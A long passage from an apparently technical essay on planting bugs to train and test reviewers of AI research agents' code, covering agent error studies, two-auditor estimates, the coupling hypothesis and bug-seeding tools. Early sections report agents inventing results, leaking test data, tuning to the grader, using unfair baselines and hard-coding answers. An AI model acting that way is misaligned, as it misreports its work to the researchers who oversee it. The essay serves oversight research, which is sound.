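Unfair baselines are probably common, but the 46.8% also includes papers with no strong baseline and papers that never test which part of a method is responsible for its results. In one case, an agent reported an error of 5.95% for a shallow tree-based model and 48.79% for a neural network, and concluded that deep models weren't necessary. But it had given only the tree-based model the recent values of the quantity to be predicted, and its own analysis then showed that the value from one hour earlier was the most useful input.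 This closely resembles the textbook flaw, except that the models received unequal information rather than unequal tuning. A reviewer who compared only the number of tuning trials would have missed it.

For metrics, the studies mostly document odd choices rather than wrong calculations, such as averaging batches incorrectly. Luo and colleagues offered the agents two equally valid measures of accuracy. When one measure came first in the instructions, Agent Laboratory reported only that one in all 20 runs. When the other came first, it reported both in 17 of 20. The AI Scientist v2 used neither measure in 16 of 40 runs. *EXP-Bench* (Kon, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists incomplete metric code as a failure type, with a prevalence of 2.15%, but an incomplete metric isn't necessarily a silently wrong one.

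This study is now mainly of historical interest. It gave agents 461 tasks from 51 machine learning papers, and even the best agent correctly completed only 0.5% of the experiments it was checked on. The most common problems were essential components missing from the code (39.7%) and badly configured software environments (29.4%). Most agents of that time didn't get far enough to make interesting silent errors.

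There is even less evidence on shape errors. Kon and colleagues report a figure of 3.22% for errors in operations on tensors, the arrays of numbers that machine learning code works with. This figure covers execution failures, where the program stopped and displayed a message, so it doesn't measure how often an operation on the wrong shapes runs without an error.

There is at least one good example of that. An agent in the study by Fei and colleagues was comparing weather forecasts on a grid of 240 longitudes and 121 latitudes, with a weight for each latitude. In simplified form, its code did this:

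```python
total = (weights * error**2).sum()    # error: time x longitude x latitude
mse = total / (weights.sum() * n_times * n_latitudes)
```

The sum of the weights already accounts for the latitudes, so the last factor should be the number of longitudes, 240. Dividing by 121 instead makes the mean squared error 1.98 times too large and its square root 1.41 times too large. The agent reported a forecast error of 37.9 metres when it should have been about 26.9. Every forecast's error grew by the same factor, so the forecasts were still ranked correctly and nothing looked odd.

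An earlier version of this code had crashed because the shapes didn't match. The agent fixed the part that crashed but left the wrong axis in the divisor. If silent shape errors often begin this way, they will tend to be near lines that the agent has just repaired, and the crash will be in the log. One case isn't enough to establish that. Fei and colleagues have no pattern for shape errors and filed this one under errors that spread from one stage to the next, so we can't tell from their counts how many other silent shape errors there were.

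### Why the counts can't be merged

Combining all these figures in one table would not give a reliable error distribution, as the two largest studies show. Shen and colleagues found code that departs from the reported method in 10% of repositories, while Fei and colleagues found it in 72% of runs. A single agent population is unlikely to fit both figures, and much of the difference must come from the tasks, definitions and counting methods.

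The studies count errors in different units. Suppose one run contains a leak, an unfair baseline and a metric bug. Fei and colleagues would record every pattern they could match to it. *RECLAIM* (2026), a study of whether agents can reproduce the claims of machine learning papers, gives each run a single main failure, so it would count one of these flaws and leave out the other two. The organiser needs another quantity for the earlier decomposition of recall, where $p_k$ is a share of all errors, not of runs. For example, leakage affects 7% of the repositories in Shen and colleagues' study but makes up 7 of the 33 inconsistencies, or 21%.

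The measured leakage rate may also depend on which runs the auditors could examine. Shen and colleagues started with 188 repositories and excluded 92. Three had no report, ten had no source code, and 79 lacked a dataset or trained model that the experiment needed. Careless runs may be more likely to leave things out, or these experiments may have used files too large to publish. If none of the excluded repositories had leakage, the rate over all 188 would be 3.7%. If all of them had it, the rate would be 53%. Neither extreme is plausible, but the 7 cases found in the other 96 repositories aren't enough to determine where the true rate falls between them.

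The mix of errors also changes from one model to another. Six of the eight agents tested by Fei and colleagues used the same framework, Claude Code, so differences among them should come mainly from the model. Each model did the same 100 tasks:

| Model | Circular validation | Weak or missing baselines | Leakage or tuning to the grader | Invented results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68 | 46 | 7 | 3 |
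| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65 | 47 | 9 | 3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 72 | 51 | 14 | 29 |
| GLM 5.2 | 64 | 36 | 14 | 6 |
| MiniMax M3 | 74 | 36 | 15 | 19 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 69 | 46 | 3 | 36 |

Circular validation hardly varies across agents, which fits Fei and colleagues' view that all the agents equally lacked outside checks. Invented results vary twelvefold. Leakage counts range from 3 to 15, but these counts are small and come from one attempt at each task.

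*RECLAIM* also has 100 runs for each of four models, and the models differ just as much there. In 19 runs, Qwen3.6-27B failed before producing any number, compared with 2 runs for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Muse Spark 1.2 measured the wrong artifact in 15 runs, compared with 4 for Qwen. A drill with a realistic mix of errors for one model may therefore be unrealistic for another, so an organiser who switches models has to count the new model's errors.

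Studies of AI-written code in general can't fill the gap. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (Gao, Tahir and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 126 studies and found that different models tend to produce different types of bugs. Such studies also often count the errors that are easy to see. *Unreliable in Practice?* (Nogueira, Vieira and Campos, 2026) classified 86,726 samples of AI-written code that had failed to compile or had crashed. It left out all silent errors, where a program runs but gives a wrong answer, because classifying those means working out what the program should have done.

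A careful audit can miss errors too. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026) compiled an answer key of 47 outdated statements in a software repository. Nine AI audit runs then found at least 9 more that were equally valid. Those errors were in documentation, but an answer key for experiments can also be incomplete.

### Estimating the errors nobody found

With two auditors who work separately, an organiser can estimate what both have missed, using the method for two debuggers from the 1977 Air Force report. Let $N$ be the number of errors present, $n_1$ and $n_2$ the numbers that each auditor finds, and $m$ the number that both find. If finding an error doesn't make it any more or less likely that the other auditor finds it too, the second auditor should find the same share of the first one's list as of all errors. So $m/n_1\approx n_2/N$, and

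$$N\approx\frac{n_1n_2}{m}.$$

If two auditors each find 50 errors and 34 are on both lists, the estimated total is 50 × 50/34 ≈ 74. Together they have found 50 + 50 − 34 = 66 different errors, so they seem to have missed only about eight.

But the same numbers can come up when far more errors have been missed. Suppose there are 100 errors, 50 easy and 50 hard, and each auditor has an 80% chance of finding any easy error and a 20% chance of finding any hard one. On average, each auditor finds 40 easy errors and 10 hard ones, or 50 in total. Both find 0.8 × 0.8 × 50 = 32 of the easy errors and 0.2 × 0.2 × 50 = 2 of the hard ones, or 34 in total. These are the same figures as above, but both auditors have missed 34 errors instead of eight.

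The estimate is too low because the auditors tend to succeed and fail on the same errors. Write $a_i$ and $b_i$ for their chances of finding error $i$, and $\bar a$ and $\bar b$ for the averages. Then, for a large number of errors,

$$\frac{n_1n_2}{m}\approx N\,\frac{\bar a\,\bar b}{\bar a\,\bar b+\mathrm{Cov}(a,b)}.$$

In the example, both averages are 0.5 and the covariance is 0.09, so the estimate is 100 × 0.25/0.34 ≈ 74. The covariance is zero if all errors are equally hard for at least one auditor to find. It is positive if errors that are hard for one auditor to find are also hard for the other, which is likely with silent errors.

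Shen and colleagues used three Claude models as auditors to propose problems. This is a reasonable way to search, but related models may well miss the same problems, so a large overlap between their lists would be weak evidence that few remained to be found.

A human and an AI system may make a better pair. In *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2026), AI reviewers of statistical analyses overlapped little with human reviewers. One AI reviewer caught code that ran without error but computed the wrong quantity, and incorrect settings such as 365 periods a year for stock-market data with about 252 trading days. If each auditor is good at finding what the other misses, the covariance is negative and the formula gives too high an estimate, which is safer than too low an estimate for an organiser who worries about overlooked errors.

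False alarms also raise the estimate, so someone has to verify every finding before counting it. If each auditor in the example also reported ten flaws that weren't real, with none in common, the estimate would rise to 60 × 60/34 ≈ 106. That is close to the true 100, but only because the false alarms happen to offset another error that lowers the estimate.

A better remedy is to estimate the number of errors of each kind separately. In the example, this gives 40 × 40/32 = 50 easy errors and 10 × 10/2 = 50 hard ones, both correct. But the second estimate depends on only two shared findings. With one shared finding it would have been 100, and with three, 33. If there are no shared findings, which could easily happen with leakage in a sample of 96 repositories, the formula gives no estimate.

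Even separate estimates can't reveal a kind of error that neither auditor can recognise. Adding 20 such errors to the example would leave $n_1$, $n_2$ and $m$ unchanged.

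## The coupling hypothesis and its limits for machine learning code

An organiser can estimate only roughly which errors agents make, so planting bugs would be easier if they did not have to match those errors. Mutation testing seems to allow this, since its operators ignore the distribution of real errors and testers still use the mutants to judge how well their tests will find real faults. Two assumptions from the 1970s justify this practice. If they also hold for people who review machine learning code, an organiser can plant simple mutants without matching them to the error counts.

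### Two assumptions about programmers and tests

*Hints on Test Data Selection* (DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward, 1978) stated both the competent programmer hypothesis and the coupling effect. The competent programmer hypothesis is that programmers "create programs that are close to being correct", so a faulty program is usually a slight variation on a correct one. The coupling effect is that tests sensitive enough to detect every simple error in a program will also detect more complex ones.

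Budd, DeMillo and colleagues (1980), in *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*, turned these into questions that one can try to prove. Let $P$ be the program under test, $\Phi$ the set of all programs close to $P$, and $\mu$ a much smaller part of $\Phi$, the mutants. Suppose $P$ gives the right answer on every input in a test set $D$. The reasoning then goes as follows:

1. $D$ kills every mutant in $\mu$ that behaves differently from $P$.
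2. By the coupling effect, $D$ also kills every program in $\Phi$ that behaves differently from $P$.
3. By the competent programmer hypothesis, $\Phi$ contains a correct program.
4. $D$ can't kill the correct program, because that program and $P$ both give the right answers on $D$. So the correct program behaves like $P$ on all inputs, and $P$ is correct.

The argument needs both assumptions. If the correct program is nowhere near $P$, killing everything in $\Phi$ is no evidence that $P$ is right.

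Budd and colleagues proved the coupling effect for some very simple languages. One is decision tables, where each rule has a yes, a no or a "don't care" for every condition, and a set of actions to take when the conditions match. A mutant replaces one "don't care" with a yes or a no. Tests that kill all the mutants that behave differently from the original table also kill every other such table with the same conditions and actions. With ten conditions and six rules, this takes at most 120 tests, out of 1,024 possible inputs.

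The proof requires every rule to have its own set of actions. Without that condition, coupling can fail even for decision tables. Budd and colleagues give two tables with four conditions each, and eight tests that kill all the mutants of the first table. The second table passes the same tests but behaves differently from the first on a ninth input.

The early evidence for the coupling effect in ordinary programs came from experiments. According to a reader's notes on *Hints on Test Data Selection*, the tests in that paper killed all of more than 22,000 selected mutants with several changes each. In 1992 Offutt reported further experiments on one class of faults, all of which supported the effect. Liu's reading notes on *Investigations of the Software Testing Coupling Effect* say that Offutt defined a simple fault as one that a single change to one statement can correct, and a complex fault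 as any other. The notes also describe a stricter version of the hypothesis, in which the complex faults are themselves mutants. Evidence for that version shows that tests for single changes also catch combinations of such changes, but people may make errors that are not such combinations.

*The Theory of Composite Faults* (2017) objects that the original hypothesis does not define a simple fault unambiguously. It proposes more narrowly that a test which detects a fault on its own will very probably still detect it when other faults are present. The exception is masking, in which one fault hides the effect of another. For example, a data leak might raise a model's accuracy by five points while a mistake in the labels lowers it by five, and a test of the final accuracy would then pass.

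### Coupling to real faults

Andrews (2005) compared mutants with real faults and found them similar, whereas faults planted by hand seemed harder to detect than real ones. But all 38 real faults came from one program of about 5,900 lines, and a later replication with another mutation tool found only a weak correlation.

Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, studied 357 faults that developers had fixed in five Java programs, using 230,000 mutants. For each fault, they prepared two sets of tests that were identical except that one included a test that exposes the fault. They ran both sets on mutants of the corrected code. If the extra test killed a mutant that the other tests had missed, they counted the fault as coupled to that mutant. They found that 73% of the faults were coupled to at least one mutant.

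Some of this coupling arises because the extra test runs more code, so the 73% overstates the relation. The extra test killed additional mutants in 94% of cases when it reached statements that no other test had reached, but in 59% when it reached no new statements, with an average gain of two mutants. The relation still held in a second experiment, which used automatically generated tests and compared only mutants in code that both sets of tests had run. For 182 of 194 faults, the test sets that detected the fault killed significantly more of these mutants than the test sets that missed it.

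*Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues, 2021) studied 1,502 high-priority bugs at Google in C++, Java, Python and Go. For 1,043 of them, about 70%, there were mutants that survived the tests in place before the fix but were caught by the tests developers added with it.

Both studies generated hundreds of mutants per fault and counted the fault as coupled if at least one of them matched. An organiser instead needs to know how likely a given mutant is to be coupled to a real fault. *How Closely are Common Mutation Operators Coupled to Real Faults* (2023) gives both figures for 32,002 mutants and 144 real faults, using a stricter scale that also takes into account why tests fail. About 51% of the faults had a strongly coupled mutant, but only 9.92% of the mutants were strongly coupled to a fault.

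The choice of operators also affects coupling with real faults. Kim, Park and Yoo (2023), in *The Inversive Relationship Between Bugs and Patches*, used a program-repair tool to generate mutants and found 14% more couplings than with the mutation tool PIT and 3% more than with Major, another mutation tool.

The faults without any coupled mutant are more informative for research code. Just and colleagues inspected all 95 of theirs. For 32, a stronger or additional operator would have helped. For the other 63 they could think of no suitable operator, and in 37 of those the programmer had used a wrong algorithm. Four others were numerical, such as this one:

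```java
if (u * v == 0)              // faulty
if ((u == 0) || (v == 0))    // corrected
```

Two very small numbers can multiply to exactly zero in floating-point arithmetic although neither of them is zero.

Petrović and colleagues inspected 50 of their 459 uncoupled bugs and found no obvious mutation operator for 23 of them. If that sample is typical, mutation testing cannot address about one in seven bugs at Google, compared with slightly more than one in six in the Java programs. Petrović and colleagues conclude that mutation testing can help to check whether an algorithm is correctly implemented, "but not whether the correct algorithm is implemented".

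### Can small changes produce real bugs?

The evidence for the competent programmer hypothesis is much more mixed. Early estimates of the share of bugs that are simple ranged from 20% to 85%. In 2014, Gopinath and colleagues counted the tokens (words and symbols of code) that bug fixes changed in more than 4,000 open-source projects. They found that most real bugs differed from the correct code by more than a typical mutation does, and concluded that the usual understanding of the hypothesis may be wrong.

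In *A new perspective on the competent programmer hypothesis* (2021), Stein, Herbold and colleagues object that many reports labelled as bugs in such projects are really requests for improvements, that fixes often include unrelated changes, and that one mutation can alter several tokens. They also think it too strict to expect a single mutation to reproduce a bug. Their own experiment used 397 verified bugs, which involved changes to 471 files. They started from the corrected code and searched for a chain of mutations that would turn it back into the faulty code.

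The eleven default operators of PIT could fully reproduce 14 of the 471 file changes. Five additional operators, including one that replaces a name with any other valid name, raised this to 27, or 6%. Most of the failures came from limits on what the operators can change and had little to do with how complicated the bug was. The operators can delete a function call but can't add one, because there are too many functions and places to choose from. They therefore couldn't reproduce any bug with a call that the correct code lacks, or many of the bugs that involved a whole conditional block.

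Stein and colleagues extrapolate from chains that got part of the way, and estimate that four or fewer mutations would be enough for 40% of the bugs and 20 or fewer for 80%. They take this as support for the hypothesis, but someone who thinks ten changes are no longer a slight variation could take the same estimate as evidence against it.

Just and colleagues also used four of the five programs in this experiment, and most of the bugs come from the same collection. Mutants are therefore coupled to most of these faults but can reproduce hardly any of them. The tests detect similar behaviour even though the code looks different, which fits the finding by Ojdanic and colleagues that similar code doesn't reliably indicate similar behaviour. An organiser can't use coupling as evidence that a mutant will look to a reviewer like something an agent wrote.

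### Killing a mutant when training is random

The usual definition of killing a mutant assumes that the original program always gives the same result, but a training script often doesn't. The starting weights, the order of the data and GPU arithmetic can vary from run to run. Suppose a correct script scores between 0.88 and 0.92 depending on the run, and a test requires at least 0.90. The correct script will sometimes fail the test, and a mutant that scores 0.01 lower on average will sometimes pass it.

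Jahangirova and Tonella (2020) therefore introduced a statistical notion of killing, which Humbatova and colleagues (2021) developed into a probability for each test input. Ahmed and colleagues use this probability to measure how realistic mutants are. They train the original script $n$ times, giving models $o_1,\dots,o_n$, and do the same with the mutant and with the script that contains the real fault. Let $X$ be either the mutant or the fault, and $x_1,\dots,x_n$ its trained models. An input $t$ with correct label $y$ kills $x_i$ if the original $o_i$ classifies it correctly and $x_i$ does not. The killing probability is the share of runs in which this happens:

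$$KP_X(t)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf 1\big[o_i(t)=y \text{ and } x_i(t)\neq y\big].$$

Ahmed and colleagues then compare a mutant $M$ with a real fault $F$ in two ways. Coupling strength is the share of the mutant's killing probability that the fault has too:

$$CS=\frac{\sum_t \min\big(KP_M(t),KP_F(t)\big)}{\sum_t KP_M(t)}.$$

Intersection over union, or overlap, also counts the inputs that expose the fault but not the mutant:

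$$IoU=\frac{\sum_t \min\big(KP_M(t),KP_F(t)\big)}{\sum_t \max\big(KP_M(t),KP_F(t)\big)}.$$

Suppose there are three test inputs and two training runs. The mutant fails on the first input in both runs, on the second in one run and on the third in neither, so its killing probabilities are (1, 0.5, 0). The fault's are (1, 1, 0.5). The minima add up to 1 + 0.5 + 0 = 1.5, which is also the mutant's total, so the coupling strength is 1.5/1.5 = 1. The maxima add up to 1 + 1 + 0.5 = 2.5, so the overlap is 1.5/2.5 = 0.6. If the two profiles were swapped, the overlap would still be 0.6, but the coupling strength would fall to 0.6 because the mutant would fail more often than the fault on the second and third inputs.

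A high coupling strength can mean only that the real fault is severe. Suppose the original always classifies 100 test images correctly, but the real fault ruins the training, so that the model gives the same answer for every image and is wrong on 90 of them. If an unrelated mutant fails on ten of the 100 images at random, about nine of those will be among the 90, for a coupling strength of 0.9. The overlap is 9/(10 + 90 − 9), or about 0.1, which shows much better how little the two have in common.

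### Mutating before or after training

Ahmed and colleagues compared two ways of making mutants. DeepCrime changes the training data or the script, for instance by mislabelling some examples, lowering the learning rate or replacing the loss function, and then trains the model from scratch. DeepMutation++ alters a trained model by adding noise to its weights, silencing neurons or removing a layer. They ran DeepMutation++ with its default settings and with increasingly aggressive ones, and used five training runs throughout.

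The real faults came from four public collections containing 221 faults, of which 86 were usable. For each fault, Ahmed and colleagues took the median over all mutants of each type and noted which type had the highest median.

| | Mutated before training | Altered after training |
|---|---|---|
| Highest median coupling strength | 56 faults (65%) | 30 faults |
| Highest median overlap | 64 faults (74%) | 22 faults |
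| Typical medians for single operators, coupling strength | about 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.5 at best |
| Medians for single operators, overlap | about 0.15 to 0.25 | below 0.2 |

Mutating before training performs better, though the 65% somewhat overstates its lead because Ahmed and colleagues counted ties in its favour. For seven faults both measures were close to zero, mostly because nearly all the models had perfect accuracy and hardly any input distinguished them. If all seven were ties, mutation before training would lead for 49 of the other 79 faults, or 62%. The significance tests also favour mutation before training, and they do not depend on how ties are counted. However, it requires about 60 to 150 times as much computation as altering a trained model, according to earlier studies.

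Some of the gap in overlap may come from how the tools select mutants. DeepMutation++ discarded altered models whose quality fell below a threshold of 0.9, which left mostly mild mutants. A mild mutant can't overlap much with a severe fault, even if the fault also causes failures on every input where the mutant fails.

Overlap is low even for the better method. For example, if a mutant has a coupling strength of 0.55, an overlap of 0.2, and killing probabilities that add up to 100, the part it shares with the fault is 55 and the maxima add up to 55/0.2 = 275. The fault's killing probabilities therefore add up to 275 − 100 + 55 = 230. More than half of what exposes the mutant also exposes the fault, but the shared part is only 55/230, or 24%, of what exposes the fault. Killing the mutant is therefore some evidence that a test set can detect the fault, but the mutant leaves most of the fault's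 behaviour untested.

### Research errors that leave the model unharmed

The 86 faults are not a sample of the errors research agents make. Ahmed and colleagues considered only classification tasks, and left out faults that crashed the program or came without test data. They excluded one whole collection because it consisted of shape faults that stop the program from running, and only one shape fault remains in the benchmark. The most common categories are badly chosen training settings and wrong activation functions, which determine a neuron's output. None of the twelve categories covers leakage, unfair comparisons or faulty metrics.

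Adding such errors to the benchmark wouldn't help much, because killing probability measures only whether a model has become worse at classifying test inputs. The four flaws in the example script show the problem:

- The metric bug averages the accuracy of batches incorrectly but leaves both models untouched. Every killing probability is zero.
- Leakage tends to make the model better on the test rows. There may be a few rows that only the clean model gets right, but they would be a side effect.
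- The untuned baseline does get more rows wrong, just as it would if the agent had openly reported using the default settings. The error lies in comparing it with a tuned network.
- The shape error makes the network give nearly the same answer for every row, so many rows would kill it. It is the only one of the four that killing probability measures well, but the example trains its models by regression, which the benchmark excludes.

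A research result can be wrong even when every model behind it works as intended. Ahmed and colleagues measure coupling between faults in models, so their medians don't apply to errors in the experiments that use those models.

### From tests to reviewers

An organiser who wants to justify planting mutants in a review drill by appeal to coupling has to accept four claims:

- The agent's faulty code is close to a correct version.
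- Mutation operators cover the small differences between the two.
- A check that catches those small differences also catches the agent's real errors.
- A human reviewer is a check of that kind.

Whether an agent's code is close to correct depends on the error. Budd and colleagues describe a competent programmer as one who has "a good understanding of the task", and agents fit that description for only some of their errors. Writing fluent code, as agents do, is a different skill. When an agent divided a forecast error by the number of latitudes instead of longitudes, it understood the task but made a slip, which can be corrected by replacing one name. Moving feature selection above the split is also a small change. But the agent that hard-coded the equations it was supposed to discover had written a program for a different task, and correcting that means writing the missing method. Fei and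 colleagues' counts of circular validation and misaligned metrics suggest that such failures of understanding are not rare.

The operators cover some of the remaining errors. Deletion, which is among the operators most often coupled to real faults in the Java programs, works well for a missing `squeeze`. But an operator that deletes or swaps single expressions can't easily move one block of code above another or give one model less information than the model it is compared with.

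For automated tests of ordinary software, there is good evidence that catching small differences means catching real errors, for around 70% of faults. This is because a test only compares the output with the right answer, and many different errors change the output. For example, the test of `loss` with perfect predictions for the targets 0 and 2 detects the missing `squeeze`, a plus sign in place of the minus, and a target shifted by one, even if the person who wrote the test thought of none of these errors.

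Reviewers who read code have no such help, because they have to notice the cause of each error, and noticing one cause doesn't make another easier to see. Someone who finds the missing `squeeze` is no more likely to wonder, a dozen lines later, whether the baseline was tuned. Reviewers also read the agent's report, which may give a false explanation for a correct number, and a test of the code can't detect that.

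However, a reviewer's method for finding planted bugs might also work on real ones. Suppose an organiser plants a leak by copying test rows into the training set. One reviewer traces the data from the loading function to the model's final score, checking at each step whether the test data could have had any influence. This method finds the planted leak and would also find feature selection done before the train-test split. Another reviewer finds the leak by adding up the row counts in the log, which would not reveal early feature selection. Both reviewers get the same credit, but the organiser could distinguish their methods by asking how they found the leak.

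During code review, Google's mutation testing system shows developers and reviewers up to seven surviving mutants per file and tells them what the mutants are. The developers respond by writing tests. Petrović and colleagues found that the more often a file had received mutants, the more test code developers changed along with it, and the fewer new mutants survived. Practice with mutants seems to have led to better tests, even against new mutants. The study is not evidence about readers, though, because nobody in it had to find a hidden bug by reading. Only experiments with reviewers can show how well that skill transfers.

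### Checks that coupling supports

Coupling is most useful for automated tests of functions with a known right answer. For example, if every forecast is off by exactly one metre, the root mean squared error should be 1, but the agent's faulty weather code would have returned 1.41. To check whether a set of tests would catch such errors, an organiser can plant mutants in the metric and loss functions and count how many the tests kill.

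The support is narrower for assertions, which are conditions that the program checks while it runs, because an assertion that catches one leakage error can miss another. For example, an assertion that no row appears in both the training and the test set would catch the copied rows, but it would miss feature selection before the split, where every row stays in its proper set.

The errors that re-execution catches depend on what the reviewer compares the new result with. Running the same script again and comparing the output with the log exposes edited numbers and logs that don't match the code, but not silent errors. Shuffling the grades at random before running the script reveals more. The models then have nothing to learn, so none should do better on average than one that always guesses the most common grade. With either leak, information about the shuffled test grades still gets into the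 training, so the models would tend to beat that level over several shuffles. Here, a check that catches a crude planted leak also catches a subtler real one, as coupling requires.

None of these checks exposes the unfair baseline. The functions return the right answers, the rows stay in their sets, and both models predict no better than chance when the grades are shuffled. An assertion that both models get equal tuning would catch the untuned ridge regression, but it would miss a comparison in which one model receives more information than the other. A reader has to judge whether a comparison is fair, whether a metric suits the question, and whether a validation could have failed. A high score on mutants is no evidence that a reviewer judges these things well.

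## Ways of making planted bugs

To test how reviewers handle unfair comparisons or badly chosen metrics, an organiser has to make bugs of those kinds. The organiser can do this in five main ways: apply mutation operators based on studies of real faults, copy patterns from past bugs into new code, tell a language model to insert a bug, give an agent an ordinary task and keep its mistakes, or collect real errors from existing runs. The leak in the example script, where feature selection uses the test grades, is a good bug to try with all five methods because it is short and harmful but passes ordinary tests.

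### Operators drawn from real faults

In *DeepCrime*, Humbatova, Jahangirova and Tonella (2021) started from three studies of real faults in deep learning code. They read the forum posts and code changes behind the faults, left out the faults that crash the program, and wrote 35 operators to imitate the rest. Their tool includes 24 of them.

DeepCrime turns a script into a syntax tree, finds the calls that build or train the model, changes an argument or inserts a new call, and turns the tree back into code. It also searches for a change strong enough to matter but too weak to ruin the model. For the operator that deletes training data, it tries deleting 99% first and then keeps halving the range until it is less than five percentage points wide. This requires about six settings with 20 training runs each, so a single planted bug can take about 120 runs.

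DeepCrime can produce at most one of the four flaws in the example script, and only in other host scripts. None of its 35 operators passes test data into training; the nearest one removes the validation set, which takes information away. None changes the code that computes a score, so DeepCrime cannot produce the metric bug either. The list includes an operator that could cause the shape error by changing a layer's output shape, but Humbatova and colleagues left it out of the tool because changes to layers lead to further changes in the network and can crash it. An organiser could create an unfair baseline by reducing the number of training rounds for the baseline alone, but DeepCrime works only on networks written with Keras, and the example's baseline is ridge regression.

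An organiser can still borrow the technique and write a new operator for the leak:

```python
selector = SelectKBest(f_regression, k=20).fit(X_tr, y_tr)   # before
selector = SelectKBest(f_regression, k=20).fit(X, y)         # after
```

The full data are still in memory after the split, so changing two variable names makes the selector pick the same 20 features as moving the selection above the split would. An organiser could use this operator to plant leaks in hundreds of scripts within seconds, but the leaks would all look alike, and after finding a few, a reviewer would search for `fit(X, y)` to find the rest.

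The organiser knows what an operator changed, but not whether the change is an error. A lower learning rate or a different batch size may be a good choice, and the organiser can only find out whether it does damage by training the model repeatedly. Basing operators on real faults doesn't guarantee realistic behaviour, since Ahmed and colleagues found little overlap between DeepCrime's mutants and real faults.

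### Patterns from past bugs

IBIR, the tool by Khanfir and colleagues, starts from a bug report. It compares the words in the report with those in the code and ranks the statements by how likely they are to be involved in the bug. It then reverses the patterns that automatic repair tools use to fix bugs, so a pattern that adds a missing statement becomes one that deletes a statement. It works down the ranking, planting one bug at a time and discarding any that don't compile.

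IBIR planted at least one bug coupled to the real fault in about 16% of cases with five attempts per fault, and in 36% with 100 attempts. Random mutants spread over the whole project did so in less than 1% of cases with 100 attempts. Much of IBIR's advantage comes from choosing the right place to plant bugs. Across whole projects, the average similarity in behaviour to the real fault was 0.166 for IBIR and 0.002 for random mutants. When both were limited to the part of the program that contained the real fault, the averages were 0.240 and 0.114, so even IBIR's bugs were poor imitations on average.

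IBIR works on Java, but its patterns are simple enough to try by hand on the example script. Suppose a user complains that the accuracy after feature selection is too good to be true. The complaint's wording is enough to locate the right line, but no single pattern plants the leak. Replacing one argument gives `fit(X, y_tr)`, which crashes because `X` has 550 rows and `y_tr` has only 330 grades. Moving the line above the split also crashes the script, because `X_tr` doesn't exist yet.

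*Semantic bug seeding* (Patra and Pradel, 2021) derives its patterns from past fixes in JavaScript programs. Its tool, SemSeed, replaces the names and values in a fix with placeholders, looks for code with the same form and similar names, and plants the bug there with names and values that suit the new place. In one real bug, a program checked that the platform was not `'win32'`, and the fix was to check that it was `'darwin'`. From this fix, SemSeed can change a check that the processor type is `'x64'` to a check that it is not `'x86'`. It chooses `'x86'` because `'x86'` relates to `'x64'` as `'win32'` relates to `'darwin'`.

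Patra and Pradel's SemSeed took patterns from 2,880 fixes and tried to reproduce 720 later bugs. It recreated 47 of them exactly, which is only 6.5% of the total but most of the 53 for which it had both a pattern and the necessary names. The study covered only single-line fixes. SemSeed can plant hundreds of thousands of bugs in an hour, but it checks only that the resulting code is valid, so some of the changes may be harmless.

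A past fix that changed `selector.fit(X, y)` to `selector.fit(X_train, y_train)` would give SemSeed a pattern for planting the leak by replacing both names at once. But that pattern wouldn't match the example script, which creates the selector and fits it in one expression.

A language model can match code by its purpose instead. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) uses one to find silent bugs in library functions. From each past bug report, the model extracts the faulty function, the conditions that trigger the bug and a way to recognise the wrong result. The tool then finds functions with a similar purpose, and the model writes tests that look for the same bug there. These tests revealed 79 previously unknown bugs, 31 of them silent. The study didn't plant any bugs, but its results suggest that similar functions tend to have similar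 bugs, so an organiser can reasonably choose host code by its purpose.

It also helps to transfer the check that detects the bug, because a bug can become harmless in its new place. Suppose the organiser transfers the leak from the selector to a step that rescales the features. Fitting that step on all the rows looks just as wrong, but rescaling never uses the grades, so a run with shuffled grades, which would expose the original leak, would show nothing here.

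### Asking a language model for a bug

*SWE-Hub* (2026), a system that produces practice tasks for coding agents, gives a model working code and a list of bug types, such as off-by-one errors. The model must insert a subtle bug without causing syntax errors or leaving comments that reveal it. To plant the leak, an organiser would add "information from the test rows reaches the model" to the list and require that the script still run to the end. This method also works for an unfair baseline or any other error that someone can describe, which makes it the most flexible of the five.

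The results can look artificial, however. *Diff-Based Code Corruption Using LLMs for Large-Scale Bugfix Benchmarking* (Szalontai, Verebics et al., 2026) examined an older collection of bugs made by GPT-4. Some had comments that pointed out the bug, and one variable had the value "bug introduction". Of the 1,414 Python programs, 832 weren't valid Python. Newer models are less likely to make these mistakes, but their bugs may still look artificial in subtler ways.

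To make planted bugs more like human ones, Szalontai and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 10,310 pairs of programs from coding contests. In each pair, the same person had submitted a wrong answer and a similar correct one. The model learned to turn the correct program into the wrong one by writing only the changes, because models that wrote out the whole program often returned it unmodified. It then made ten attempts on each of 3,438 correct programs. The researchers discarded duplicates, invalid code, programs that differed too much from the original and programs that still passed every test. This left 12,629 bugs, or 37% of the attempts.

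Small models became better at fixing bugs after training on this collection, which Szalontai and colleagues take as a sign that its bugs are realistic. The evidence is indirect, since practice on unrealistic bugs might help too. Szalontai and colleagues also excluded training pairs in which the wrong program was only missing some lines, although missing code is the most common fault in the field data of Duraes and colleagues. To fine-tune a model on agents' errors in the same way, an organiser would need thousands of faulty experiments with corrections, but the audit by Shen and colleagues found only 33 inconsistencies.

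A failing test confirms that a planted change is a bug, but a filter that requires one would discard the leak, because every function in the leaky script works correctly. Without such a filter, people may be unsure whether a change is a bug. In *Challenging Bug Prediction and Repair Models with Synthetic Bugs* (2023), 97 people judged 500 artificial changes that had survived the tests. They found it harder to tell whether a change was a bug or harmless when it came from BugFarm, the tool introduced in that study, than when it came from two other tools. To confirm a leak, the organiser can run the script with shuffled grades. An unfair baseline needs a different check, such as tuning the baseline properly and comparing again.

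### Mistakes made on an ordinary task

A mistake an agent makes while trying to do a task well is a real error, even if whoever set the task hoped for one. In *BugPilot*, Sonwane, White and colleagues (2025) compared errors induced this way with bugs made on request, using an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4 and a pool of 128 Python projects. For the requested bugs, they told the agent to insert a bug so subtle that finding it would take a debugger. To induce errors, they told it to think of a new feature and add it without breaking anything, making related changes in at least two files. They then ran each project's tests and kept the versions that failed at least one.

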